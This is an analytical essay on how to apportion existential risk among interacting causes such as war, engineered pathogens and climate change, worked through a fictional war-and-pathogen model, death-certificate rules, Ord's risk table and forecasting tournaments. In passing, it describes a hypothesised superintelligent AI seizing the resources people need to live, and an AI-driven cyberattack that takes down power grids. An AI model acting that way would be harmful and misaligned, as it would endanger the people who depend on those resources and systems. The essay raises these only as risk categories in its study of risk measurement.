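# How much each cause contributes to a catastrophic risk when causes interact

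## The problem: one catastrophe, several causes

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and existential risk is the probability that such an event happens. Researchers usually study this risk one hazard at a time. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change each have their own specialists and literature. But the hazards affect each other. A war can ruin the hospitals that would have contained an epidemic, and a run of failed harvests can start a war. When a catastrophe needs several causes, or one cause does its damage by making another more likely, it is hard to say how much of the risk comes from each. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty separating the effects of smoking and asbestos, and courts face it when two companies have exposed the same worker to the same dust.

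Rafael Harth illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in *Existential Risk is a single category*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group later ends the world with an engineered virus. Harth thinks that whether this counts as existential risk from nuclear weapons or from bioterrorism has no definite answer, and that nobody needs one.

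The argument starts from the definition of existential risk as the probability of a set of outcomes, which the definition picks out without mentioning their causes. This seems to match the literature. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on existential risk, uses a definition adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential, whatever the cause. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys the competing definitions. The choices at issue there include whether to define a catastrophe before or after the fact, and whether the loss is one of expected value or of potential. Those are disagreements about what is lost and how to measure it. So "existential risk from nuclear weapons" is not a part of existential risk in the way that the population of France is a part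 of the population of Europe. Every resident of Europe lives in one country or another, but the catastrophe in Harth's story has several causes and can't be assigned to just one of them.

A cause's total contribution also matters in practice. Someone who works on climate change and wants to know how that work affects existential risk needs to know how much it changes the total probability of catastrophe, and therefore how much climate change contributes to that total. The usual framing instead gives the probability that the world ends with climate change as the obvious main cause. The two figures can be far apart, because a hazard that is almost never the final cause of a catastrophe may still do a great deal of harm by making other hazards worse. For the same reason, Harth sees little value in talk of "second-order" existential risks, since a percentage point of extinction risk matters equally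 to someone choosing between projects whether the path to it has one step or five. Work on climate change could also raise the total risk, for example if a policy slowed the economic growth that helps societies absorb other losses.

This is sound advice on choosing what to work on. It requires a single scale on which to compare different policies. One reader of the post questioned the view's usefulness on the grounds that nuclear war and climate change are too different for a single policy to prevent both, but the argument doesn't depend on such a policy. The familiar labels are still somewhat useful, and Harth grants that they are fine as an approximation. They work best where hazards rarely interact. An asteroid large enough to sterilise the planet would do so with or without a war, so the risk "from" such asteroids and the contribution of such asteroids are nearly equal.

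Another objection in the discussion went deeper. Scientific thinking works by isolating factors, a reader argued, and direct effects are much easier to reason about than remote ones. Harth replied that the new framing still lets people isolate a factor, and only stops them from ignoring part of what it does. (The reader doubted that anyone could manage this over fifty years or more.)

That reply contains two demands that are in tension: to isolate the effect of nuclear war and to leave nothing out. The obvious way to isolate war is to hold everything else fixed, but this omits any effect war has by making a biological attack more likely. We can include that effect by letting everything else change in response to war. Then the figure for war includes deaths from a virus, and an equally complete figure for the virus includes many of the same deaths.

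### Factors, arrows and interventions

Meeting both demands takes some vocabulary, most of it from statistics and epidemiology. A risk model consists of a set of factors, the causal links between them, and the probability of the bad outcome for each combination of factors. Drawing each factor as a point and each link as an arrow gives a causal graph. Convergence Analysis published graphs of this sort for existential risk. One of the examples runs, roughly:

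bioengineering research → dangerous pathogen → pandemic → collapse of civilisation → extinction

Spelling out the steps has two benefits. It shows where the chain can break, since a new pathogen need not cause a pandemic and a pandemic need not end civilisation. It also shows where somebody could step in, early on with stricter norms about publishing research, or very late with seed banks that help survivors to farm again. Some paths skip steps, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory by accident before anyone has decided to use it. By the group's own account, though, the diagrams were not meant to capture feedback or interactions between different risks. Harth's story is made of such interactions. With the partial collapse folded into the war, it needs at least two paths:

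war → pathogen release → catastrophe

war → catastrophe

The release is a mediator here, meaning a factor on a causal path between another factor and the outcome. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) divides a cause's total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through the mediators. Which effects count as direct depends on which factors the modeller includes in the graph. The arrow from war straight to catastrophe covers famine, cold, the loss of medicine and any other intermediate factors the modeller left out. If the modeller adds famine as a separate factor, some of war's direct effect becomes indirect, although nothing about war has changed.

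Interaction is the amount by which the combined effect of two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. It is distinct from mediation, though the two are easy to confuse. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use lung cancer rates that Hilt and colleagues reported in 1986. The rate was 0.12% among people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone, and 4.51% with both. Smoking alone therefore adds 0.83 percentage points and asbestos alone adds 0.55, for a total of 1.38, but the two together add 4.39. The difference of 3.01 points is the interaction, and it is more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

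Asbestos and smoking can interact without asbestos making anyone smoke. In Harth's story, the collapse may make the attack more likely, which is mediation, and it may also leave the world less able to survive the attack, which is interaction. *Causal models in epidemiology* treats interaction as a basic feature of causal chains that makes the contribution of any single factor very difficult to estimate. It also warns against settling the "main effects" first and adding interaction afterwards as a correction. The lung cancer figures support this warning, because the correction would make up most of the combined effect.

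An intervention sets a factor to a chosen value from outside and lets everything downstream respond. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) gives the standard method for this on a causal graph, which is to delete every arrow that points into the factor, fix the factor at the chosen value, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The intervention is usually written do(X = x), and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y in the altered model.

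This can differ a great deal from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happened to take that value. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, give the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for the sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if both work equally well, because its patients were in poorer health to begin with. An intervention removes the arrow from the patient's health to the choice of treatment, which removes the distortion. Historical data on wars and epidemics were recorded without such interventions, so they can be distorted in the same way.

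### Three questions in one phrase

"How much does this factor contribute?" can mean any of the following.

- If this factor changed, how much would the probability of catastrophe change?
- What part of the total probability belongs to each factor, if the parts must add up to the total?
- A catastrophe has happened. What caused it?

Someone deciding what to fund or forbid needs to know how the outcome would change as a result. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) calls this forward causal inference. It contrasts this with reverse causal inference, which goes from an outcome back to its causes, and traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843. There is broad agreement that forward questions should be answered by comparing the outcome under one setting of a factor with the outcome under another, but how to answer reverse questions is much less clear.

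A lawsuit that Dawid and Musio discuss shows why. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A woman who is still deciding whether to take Lipitor can use the probabilities of diabetes with and without the drug, which good data could in principle supply. A woman who took it for three years and now has diabetes already knows that both events happened. She wants to know whether the drug caused her diabetes, and that depends on what would have happened to her without it, which nobody observed. The court, which ruled for Pfizer, also separated the general question from the individual one. It asked whether Lipitor can cause diabetes at all, and separately whether it had done so in the women chosen as test cases.

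Working backwards also raises the problem of where to stop. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) points out that any cause may itself be the effect of an earlier one, and that it is unclear how to separate the near causes from those behind them. In Harth's story, the virus ended the world, and so did the group that released it. But the group might have failed without the collapse, and the collapse came from weapons that somebody had decided to build.

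Dividing a total among its causes is a separate task, and in some fields it is straightforward. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) starts with a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. In classical physics it makes sense to ask which contributed more, because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. The effects of smoking and asbestos on lung cancer rates do not add in this way. The 3.01 points of interaction come from the two causes together, and the four rates do not determine how to divide those points between them. Anyone who wants to give each cause a share must choose a rule for splitting the interaction and defend it.

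Confusing these questions leads to mistakes. Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction, which usually means the proportion of cases that would disappear if a risk factor did. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people saw a figure of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors and concluded that the other 75% of the disease was not understood. They misread an estimate of how many cases would disappear as a division of all cases into explained and unexplained. A known risk factor may also have contributed to cancers that would have occurred anyway, and the 25% does not include such cases.

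The opposite error also occurs. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* examines the Global Burden of Disease, a large statistical project that assigns each unit of lost health to a single cause. Causes are often not independent, so eliminating one would not necessarily save exactly the losses listed beside it in the project's tables, though readers might assume it would.

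### The war-and-pathogen model

Two factors are enough to produce all of these difficulties. The model below and its numbers are fictional, so they are no guide to the real probability of a war or an epidemic.

Over some fixed period, a war may happen and a dangerous pathogen may be released. The probability of war is 0.20. The probability of a release is 0.10 if there is a war and 0.02 if there isn't. The probability of catastrophe is 0.50 if there are both, 0.05 if there is only a war, 0.10 if there is only a release, and 0 if there is neither. The graph has two paths from war to catastrophe, one direct and one through the release.

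We get the total risk by multiplying the probability of each of the four possible combinations by the probability of catastrophe within it, then adding the results.

| War | Release | Probability of the combination | Probability of catastrophe given the combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
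| No | Yes | 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.0016 |
| No | No | 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 1.000 | | **0.0206** |

The total risk is 2.06%, which is the probability of a single event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the probability of a catastrophe is not interchangeable with an expected loss.

War contributes to the risk in three ways. It can cause the catastrophe without any pathogen, it makes a release five times as likely (0.10 against 0.02), and it makes any release that happens five times as deadly (0.50 against 0.10). The interaction comes from the third. War alone adds 0.05 to the probability of catastrophe and a release alone adds 0.10, but the two together add 0.50, which is 0.35 more than the sum of their separate effects. The model also differs from the lung cancer case in that war affects the chance of a release, whereas Luo and colleagues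 assume that neither of their two factors affects the other.

Because of the same link, observing a release changes the probability of war, but causing one does not. The total probability of a release is 0.036, made up of 0.020 for a release in wartime and 0.016 for one in peacetime. Someone who learns only that a release has occurred should put the probability of war at 0.020 / 0.036, or about 56%, because releases are more common in war. If someone outside the model instead releases the pathogen regardless of what else is going on, the intervention removes the arrow from war to release, and the probability of war stays at 20%. Forcing a war to happen leaves that arrow in place, so the probability of a release rises to 0.10.

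War and release occur together only 2% of the time, but that combination accounts for 1.00 of the 2.06 percentage points of total risk, or nearly half. Harth's story is one in which both occur.

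## Filing each catastrophe under a single cause

A table of existential risks usually has one row for each hazard. In the war-and-pathogen model, a catastrophe that involves both a war and a release belongs in two rows, but the rows add up to the total only if it is counted in one. A common solution is a single-cause label, which assigns the whole catastrophe to one cause, usually the last one in the sequence or the most prominent.

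The best-known table of this kind is in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. It gives Ord's personal estimates of the chance that each source leads to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
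| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord warned that each figure gives only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. The book deals separately with "risk factors" such as great-power war, which raise other risks. Almost four years later, *The Precipice Revisited* reassessed four of the risks: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer on the worst path and partly because climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the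 last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was close to expiring, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. The news on pandemics and AI was mixed. For instance, vaccines had arrived far faster than experts expected, but language models might help more people engineer a pathogen.

Ord discusses that last danger under pandemics. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, puts much the same event under AI, with the model's biological capabilities as the hazard and the release of the weapon as the consequence. Both choices are reasonable. Chin reviewed the published lists of AI catastrophes and found their categories "fairly subjective". The problem also extends beyond borderline cases. In May 2025 Scientific American published an account of a study of how AI might wipe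 out humanity by exploiting nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. Any such extinction would fit two rows of Ord's table.

Some catastrophes don't fit a single category even when the categories are broad. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* loosely groups the possible causes into external threats, such as an asteroid, and human-made threats, such as war. A volcanic winter that sets off a war over food belongs in both groups.

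### First link or last link

Suppose that whenever the model produces both a war and a release, the release comes second. The last-link rule then assigns every catastrophe involving a release to the pathogen. These catastrophes account for 1.16 percentage points of risk (1.00 with war and 0.16 without). War is assigned the remaining 0.90 of the 2.06-point total, so the pathogen looks like the bigger problem. But war was present in catastrophes worth 1.90 points, and the rule assigns more than half of that risk to the pathogen.

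Death certificates use nearly the opposite rule. On the World Health Organization's standard form, a doctor writes the immediate cause of death on the top line, then works back line by line to the disease or injury that started the chain. Most mortality tables count this starting point, called the underlying cause. If an old man breaks his hip in a fall, spends weeks in bed and dies of pneumonia, the death normally counts as a fall. Contributing conditions that weren't part of the chain go in a separate part of the form, and most headline statistics leave them out.

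If we treat war as the start of every chain in which both occur, this rule produces a very different table from the same model.

| Rule | War | Pathogen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last link | 0.90 | 1.16 | 2.06 |
| Underlying cause | 1.90 | 0.16 | 2.06 |

The pathogen's share of the risk falls from 56% to 8%, though the pathogen has not changed and the arithmetic in both tables is correct. A reader who sees only one table cannot tell that 1.00 point of the risk could have gone in either row. A measure against either hazard would reduce some of that risk.

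*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an exchange on an online forum, raises the same puzzle with the order reversed. In its example, a pandemic decimates humanity and a war then causes the permanent collapse of civilisation. People usually think of the pandemic as the existential risk and of war as something that makes such risks worse, but here the war came last. The post also argues that probability theory can't separate the two roles, because "the catastrophe is more likely given the factor" is mathematically equivalent to "the factor is more likely given the catastrophe". A causal graph does better because its arrows point one way, but it doesn't determine which cause to file the catastrophe under, since both rows of the table above come from the same graph.

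### Where forecasters draw the line

Forecasting questions need a rule for assigning a catastrophe to a single cause, because somebody will eventually have to decide whether each question came true. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters on a public website estimate the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs by 2100, will be due to a particular cause. The series counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters have put the chance at 22% for nuclear war, 10% for climate change or geoengineering, and 20.6% for "other risks".

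One question about AI in the series specifies that the catastrophe must be "principally due" to AI systems. That works when one cause is much larger than the rest, but it helps little with a war that made a virus deadlier. At one time the forecasts for six of the series' causes added up to 105%, not counting engineered pandemics. That could happen without anyone being confused about causes. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that different people answer each question, and that the answers needn't exclude each other, since there could be a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060.

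The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, had a more careful rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* explains that the questions covered "incidents involving nuclear weapons" so that nobody had to decide which attacks amounted to a war. They included a terrorist bomb but not a power-plant accident. Deaths counted as nuclear if they would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year, so deaths from a nuclear winter could count. A panel of experts would decide disputed cases.

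Suppose that the war in the model is nuclear and that the release follows six months later. Without the weapons, the probability of catastrophe would drop from 0.50 to 0.10 even if the release still happened, so the catastrophe plausibly counts as nuclear. Without the release, the probability would drop to 0.05, so the same test would also count it under pathogens, and it goes in both rows. But if the release and the deaths come fourteen months after the last nuclear explosion, the catastrophe drops out of the nuclear row, which falls from 1.90 to 0.90. The war is just as destructive and the virus just as deadly, but the timing has changed relative to a deadline that the organisers had to set somewhere.

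In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about AI being "a proximate cause" of the human population falling below 5,000. The word "a" lets a catastrophe count under AI even if something else also caused it. The answers to several such questions therefore don't add up to a total.

How the causes compare can also depend on the threshold for the outcome. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. For extinction, or a fall to under 5,000 people, the figures were 0.074% and 0.38%. The forecast for nuclear weapons is thus nearly twice the one for AI at the lower threshold, but only about a fifth of it at the higher one.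 Both comparisons could be right, since a hazard that could kill hundreds of millions of people may be unlikely to kill the last few thousand. But indirect contributions are also easiest to miss in the extinction table. If a nuclear war killed a fifth of humanity and a virus killed the weakened survivors decades later, the one-year rule would attribute the first event to nuclear weapons and the extinction to the virus.

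The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, while their medians for the separate causes add up to about 0.47%. The gap isn't good evidence of risk from combinations of causes, because the forecasters estimated the total separately, medians don't have to add up, and the figures for pathogens came from a later survey. The gap would also include the risk from hazards that nobody named.

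### Competing causes

Even if the causes never affected each other and every catastrophe had an obvious label, the rows of the table could still mislead someone who wants to know what reducing one cause would achieve, because escaping one cause leaves people exposed to the others. A child whom a vaccine saves from measles can still die of malaria, and a civilisation that avoids a pandemic can still destroy itself in a war.

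For independent risks with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

When risks are independent, reducing one raises the chance of survival by the size of the reduction multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. An example is a set of three independent risks with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Change | Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points |
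|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 8.91% | |
| Cut the 0.9 risk to 0.85 | 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 13.365% | 4.455 |
| Cut the 0.1 risk to 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 9.405% | 0.495 |
| Remove the 0.01 risk entirely | 0.10 × 0.90 × 1.00 = 9.00% | 0.09 |

Cutting the largest risk by 0.05 raises the chance of survival nine times as much as the same cut to the second. Work on the second risk usually doesn't affect survival, because nine times out of ten the largest risk ends the world anyway. Preventing the largest catastrophe ensures survival unless one of the two smaller risks ends the world.

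*The Precipice* has an appendix on surprising effects of this sort when risks combine. They also appear with less extreme numbers. Independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Removing the smaller one lowers the total by 8 percentage points and removing the larger lowers it by 18, so the larger is more than twice as important although it is exactly twice as big. Removing one risk also raises the value of removing the other. Once the 10% risk is gone, removing the 20% risk lowers the total by 20 points instead of 18.

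Over long periods the effect can be enormous. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies it to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. The estimate assumed a population of ten billion people over the next million years, and took no account of the other ways in which that future might end. Thorstad splits the risk in each century into a biological part b and a non-biological part n, so that the total is r = b + n. A 1% cut in b, kept up in every century, then adds about

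10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

expected years of human life. Because b is small next to r, this is close to 10¹² × 0.01b / r², and doubling the total risk makes the same biosecurity programme about a quarter as valuable. On one of the original models, the programme cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's correction raises that to between $7,100 and $20,000. With a total risk of 1%, the original figures survive almost unchanged.

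So a high estimate of total existential risk can weaken the case for working on one part of it, which is not how people usually use such estimates. I find the arithmetic convincing given its assumptions, but the formula r = b + n counts each catastrophe under only one cause. Thorstad assumes for simplicity that biological and non-biological catastrophes never occur in the same century, so a wartime release that ends the world has to be assigned to either b or n before the calculation starts.

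Interaction can also make preventing one risk more useful when another is present. When risks are independent, the presence of one makes preventing another less useful. In the war-and-pathogen model, however, preventing a release lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.10 in peacetime and by 0.45 in wartime, because most of the risk that a release can add depends on war.

### When labels do little harm

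Real risks are neither perfectly independent nor perfectly linked. To test how much the assumption matters, we can combine Ord's figures in three ways: as if the catastrophes could never coincide (full anti-correlation), as if they were independent, and as if the smaller ones struck only in worlds where the largest struck too (full correlation).

| Assumption | Total risk | Fall if engineered pandemics vanished |
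|---|---|---|
| Full anti-correlation | 19.0% | 3.3 points |
| Independence | 17.8% | 2.8 points |
| Full correlation | 10.0% | 0 points |

The totals differ by less than a factor of two, which is smaller than the uncertainty Ord allows for in each row, so someone who only wants the total can assume independence. The choice of assumption matters more in the last column, where ending engineered pandemics would either remove their whole row from the total or leave the total unchanged. None of the three assumptions distinguishes a war that causes a pandemic from a war and a pandemic with a common cause.

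Labels are still useful in practice because they divide the labour, and nobody can be an expert in every risk. A commenter in the forum exchange about risk factors pointed out that what counts as an outside factor depends on one's job. A specialist in biological policy will treat great-power conflict as external, and someone trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism that way. Direct effects are also easier to study, since a laboratory can measure how well a filter removes a virus but not how a war would change the motives of the people who might release one.

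A label is most useful when the same remedy works for everything under it. Ord's examples of promising defences against pandemics include cleaner indoor air and sequencing methods that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen in waste water. Both work whether the pathogen is natural or engineered, and both would work in wartime if people kept them running. "Pandemic" is therefore a useful category for the people who build these defences.

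Defenders of labels can add that the error is small when the risks are small and nearly independent, but the model shows that near-independence is the condition that matters. The model's total risk is only 2.06%, yet nearly half of that comes from catastrophes that could be filed under either of two rows. Suppose instead that a release has the same 3.6% probability with or without a war, and that each event ends the world by its own separate route, with probability 0.05 for war and 0.10 for a release. The total risk is then about 1.36%, and less than 0.3% of that total comes from catastrophes with a disputed label, which are those where both routes would have proved fatal.

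### Many small causes

Single-cause labels work worst when no single cause could have produced the catastrophe. Threats to other species give some idea of how common this is. The black-footed ferret is threatened by habitat loss and by the decline of its prey, prairie dogs, which hunting and plague caused together. Poaching and habitat loss both threaten rhinos. It is common for several pressures to wear down a population, although humans differ from these species in that neither hunting nor habitat loss is about to drive us extinct.

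In *The Precipice*, Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats this view as typical of how people think about AI and contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources that people need to live. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. That trigger may be modest, because most of the damage has already been done.

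Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate.

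The last-link rule would probably put this catastrophe under war. A rule based on the trigger would give the cyberattack, and one based on the earliest cause might give propaganda or unemployment. "AI" would cover most of the story, but only because it is broad enough to include problems that researchers usually put in separate categories. Kasirzadeh objects to this separation because people who study AI's social harms and people who study extinction use different frameworks, and nobody may be watching a danger that builds up between the two fields.

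A table can omit such a danger completely. Suppose five independent disruptions each have a probability of one half, and they cause a collapse only if all five occur. The probability of collapse is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is close to Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. A researcher who asked whether each disruption could end civilisation by itself would write zero in all five rows.

Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and leaves probabilities to other work, so it remains an open question whether AI's social harms really combine like this. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but much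 weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the economies it disrupted did not collapse for good.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and a simpler model would only hide it. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Specialists would keep their labels, but somebody would also be responsible for noticing when a problem in one sector was making another sector's problems worse, which a table with one row per cause gives nobody a reason to do.

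## The effect of changing one factor

An organization that monitors one sector will eventually want to know how much safer the world would be without the problem it monitors. That depends on the problem's total effect. A factor's total effect is the whole change in the probability of catastrophe when someone sets the factor to a new value and lets the consequences follow.

### Observing a release and causing one

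In the war-and-pathogen model, news of a release raises the probability of war to about 56%, which makes the probability of catastrophe

0.556 × 0.50 + 0.444 × 0.10 = 0.32

Imposing a release from outside leaves the probability of war at 20%, so the probability of catastrophe is only

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18

The same pathogen is loose in both cases, but the first figure is higher because a release is also evidence of war, and war makes a release deadlier. Using 32% as the probability of catastrophe from causing a release would overstate it by almost 80%. The error is smaller for the absence of a release. Learning that there will be no release lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2.06% to 0.93%, while preventing one lowers it to 1.00%. Learning this lowers the probability slightly more because the absence of a release is also weak evidence of peace.

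One reply in *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating what someone manipulates as the cause and what changes in response as the effect. When a person pushes a sofa, they manipulate the force, so the force is the cause and the sofa's movement is the effect.

In this model, observing war and intervening to set it give the same probability of catastrophe, because no arrow points into war for an intervention to delete. With war, the probability is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Without war, only a release can cause a catastrophe, so the probability is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%.

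| | War | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe if someone imposes the factor | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Probability of catastrophe if someone prevents it | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Total effect of going from absent to present | 9.3 points | 17.0 points |
| Removal effect, starting from today's 2.06% | 1.86 points | 1.06 points |

The removal effect is how much the probability of catastrophe would fall if the factor disappeared and everything downstream of it changed in response. It is much smaller than the total effect in the row above because it is measured from the actual world, where war and release are both unlikely.

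Removing a factor also lowers the risk by slightly less than the total risk from catastrophes in which that factor is present. Catastrophes involving war account for 1.90 percentage points of risk, but removing war lowers the risk by only 1.86. In the 20% of cases where war would have broken out, enforcing peace still leaves a 0.2% chance that a peacetime release ends the world, which accounts for the other 0.04 points. The gap is wider for the pathogen. Catastrophes involving a release account for 1.16 points, but 0.10 points would remain without the release because the war would have been fatal anyway.

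*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses an identity to split existential risk into the part in which a specified catastrophe occurs and the part in which it doesn't. It warns that this split doesn't establish that the catastrophe contributed to the outcome. The identity would hold even if the catastrophe had no effect on the outcome.

Divided by the total risk, the removal effect becomes the epidemiologists' attributable fraction, which *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* defines as

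(P(Y = 1) − P(Yᵃ⁼⁰ = 1)) / P(Y = 1)

where Y = 1 means that the bad outcome occurs and Yᵃ⁼⁰ is the outcome if the exposure a were absent. In the model this is 90% for war and 51% for a release. (The two exceed 100% because each includes catastrophes that needed both.)

Researchers can estimate this effect from ordinary data if certain assumptions hold. One is that, among cases with the same recorded background, exposure is unrelated to the outcomes each case would have with and without it. Dawid and Musio's doctor, who prefers one treatment for sicker patients, violates this assumption unless the data record how sick each patient was. Another is that a case observed at some level of exposure has the outcome it would have had if someone had assigned it that level. This can fail when different ways of removing a factor have different results.

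### Great-power war

Ord's measure of a risk factor's contribution in *The Precipice* is a removal effect. It compares the risk at the factor's present level with the risk at its lowest level, which we can write as

P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its minimum)

This measure works for things that come in degrees, such as international tension, as well as for events that either happen or don't. It also measures risk factors on the same scale as hazards that could destroy humanity directly. Ord acknowledges that a factor could raise the risk over part of its range and lower it over another part, so its minimum might not be the safest level.

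Ord's main example is war between great powers. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord imagines pressing a button that guarantees there will be no such war over the next century. Ord thinks this would remove about a tenth of the existential risk. A tenth of one in six is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than the combined risk from five of the nine rows in Ord's table, including nuclear war and climate change. But adding war as a tenth row would count much of its contribution twice, because the figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons already include it.

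The book words the thought experiment differently. It asks how much of the risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Taken literally, that describes an observation. Unlike pressing a button to prevent war, learning that the century would be free of great-power war would also be evidence of other facts, for instance that the century's leaders were competent and its crises were mild. Some of the drop in risk would come from those other facts, which the absence of war doesn't cause.

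A variant of the model shows how much this can matter. In this variant, 36% of periods are tense, and wars and releases happen only in those periods. In a tense period, the probability of war is five in nine, and the probability of a release is 10% whether or not there is a war. The four combinations of war and release then have exactly the same probabilities as before, and we keep the probability of catastrophe within each combination the same. But war no longer causes releases, because tension now causes both.

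| | Original model | Variant with tension |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 2.06% | 2.06% |
| Risk after learning that there will be no war | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Risk after preventing war | 0.20% | 0.36% |
| Removal effect of war | 1.86 points | 1.70 points |

In the variant, preventing war leaves the tension in place, so the probability of a release remains 3.6%. No amount of data on wars, releases and catastrophes could distinguish the two models, because they predict the same frequencies. A researcher with data on tension could distinguish them by comparing tense periods that had a war with tense periods that didn't. If the variant is correct, releases would be equally common in both.

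Ord's estimate makes most sense as the effect of removing the threat of great-power war, including the fear of war and the preparations for it, which is a bigger change than preventing the fighting. The reasons Ord gives in the interview are that the world would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. States build weapons because they fear a war, even in decades when none occurs, so the arms race would continue if the button prevented war without anybody knowing. Ord also counts the Cold War as a possible example of the kind of conflict in question, and attributes the percentage point to the current "threat" of great-power war.

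The estimate is a rough personal judgement. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes, quotes the passage as one of the claims whose basis needs checking. It also includes the question of how anyone can estimate causal effects when the event has little or no precedent.

### A model with separate pathways

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) tried to break the problem into smaller judgements. Clare looked at the United States, China, India and Russia. He put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war would have to be roughly thirty times as severe to kill everyone. Clare thought this very unlikely but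 hard to rule out, because the death tolls of past wars have a long tail.

Such a war could lead to an existential catastrophe in several ways. A nuclear exchange might cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare put the chance of this at perhaps 5%, lowering an earlier estimate of 11% because the underlying science is disputed. The victor might also impose its values on the world permanently. Clare gave a 1% chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a war and a 1% chance that the resulting regime could never be overthrown, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. Clare's estimate of the chance that a second disaster would cause an existential catastrophe in a world weakened by the war was of the same order of magnitude.

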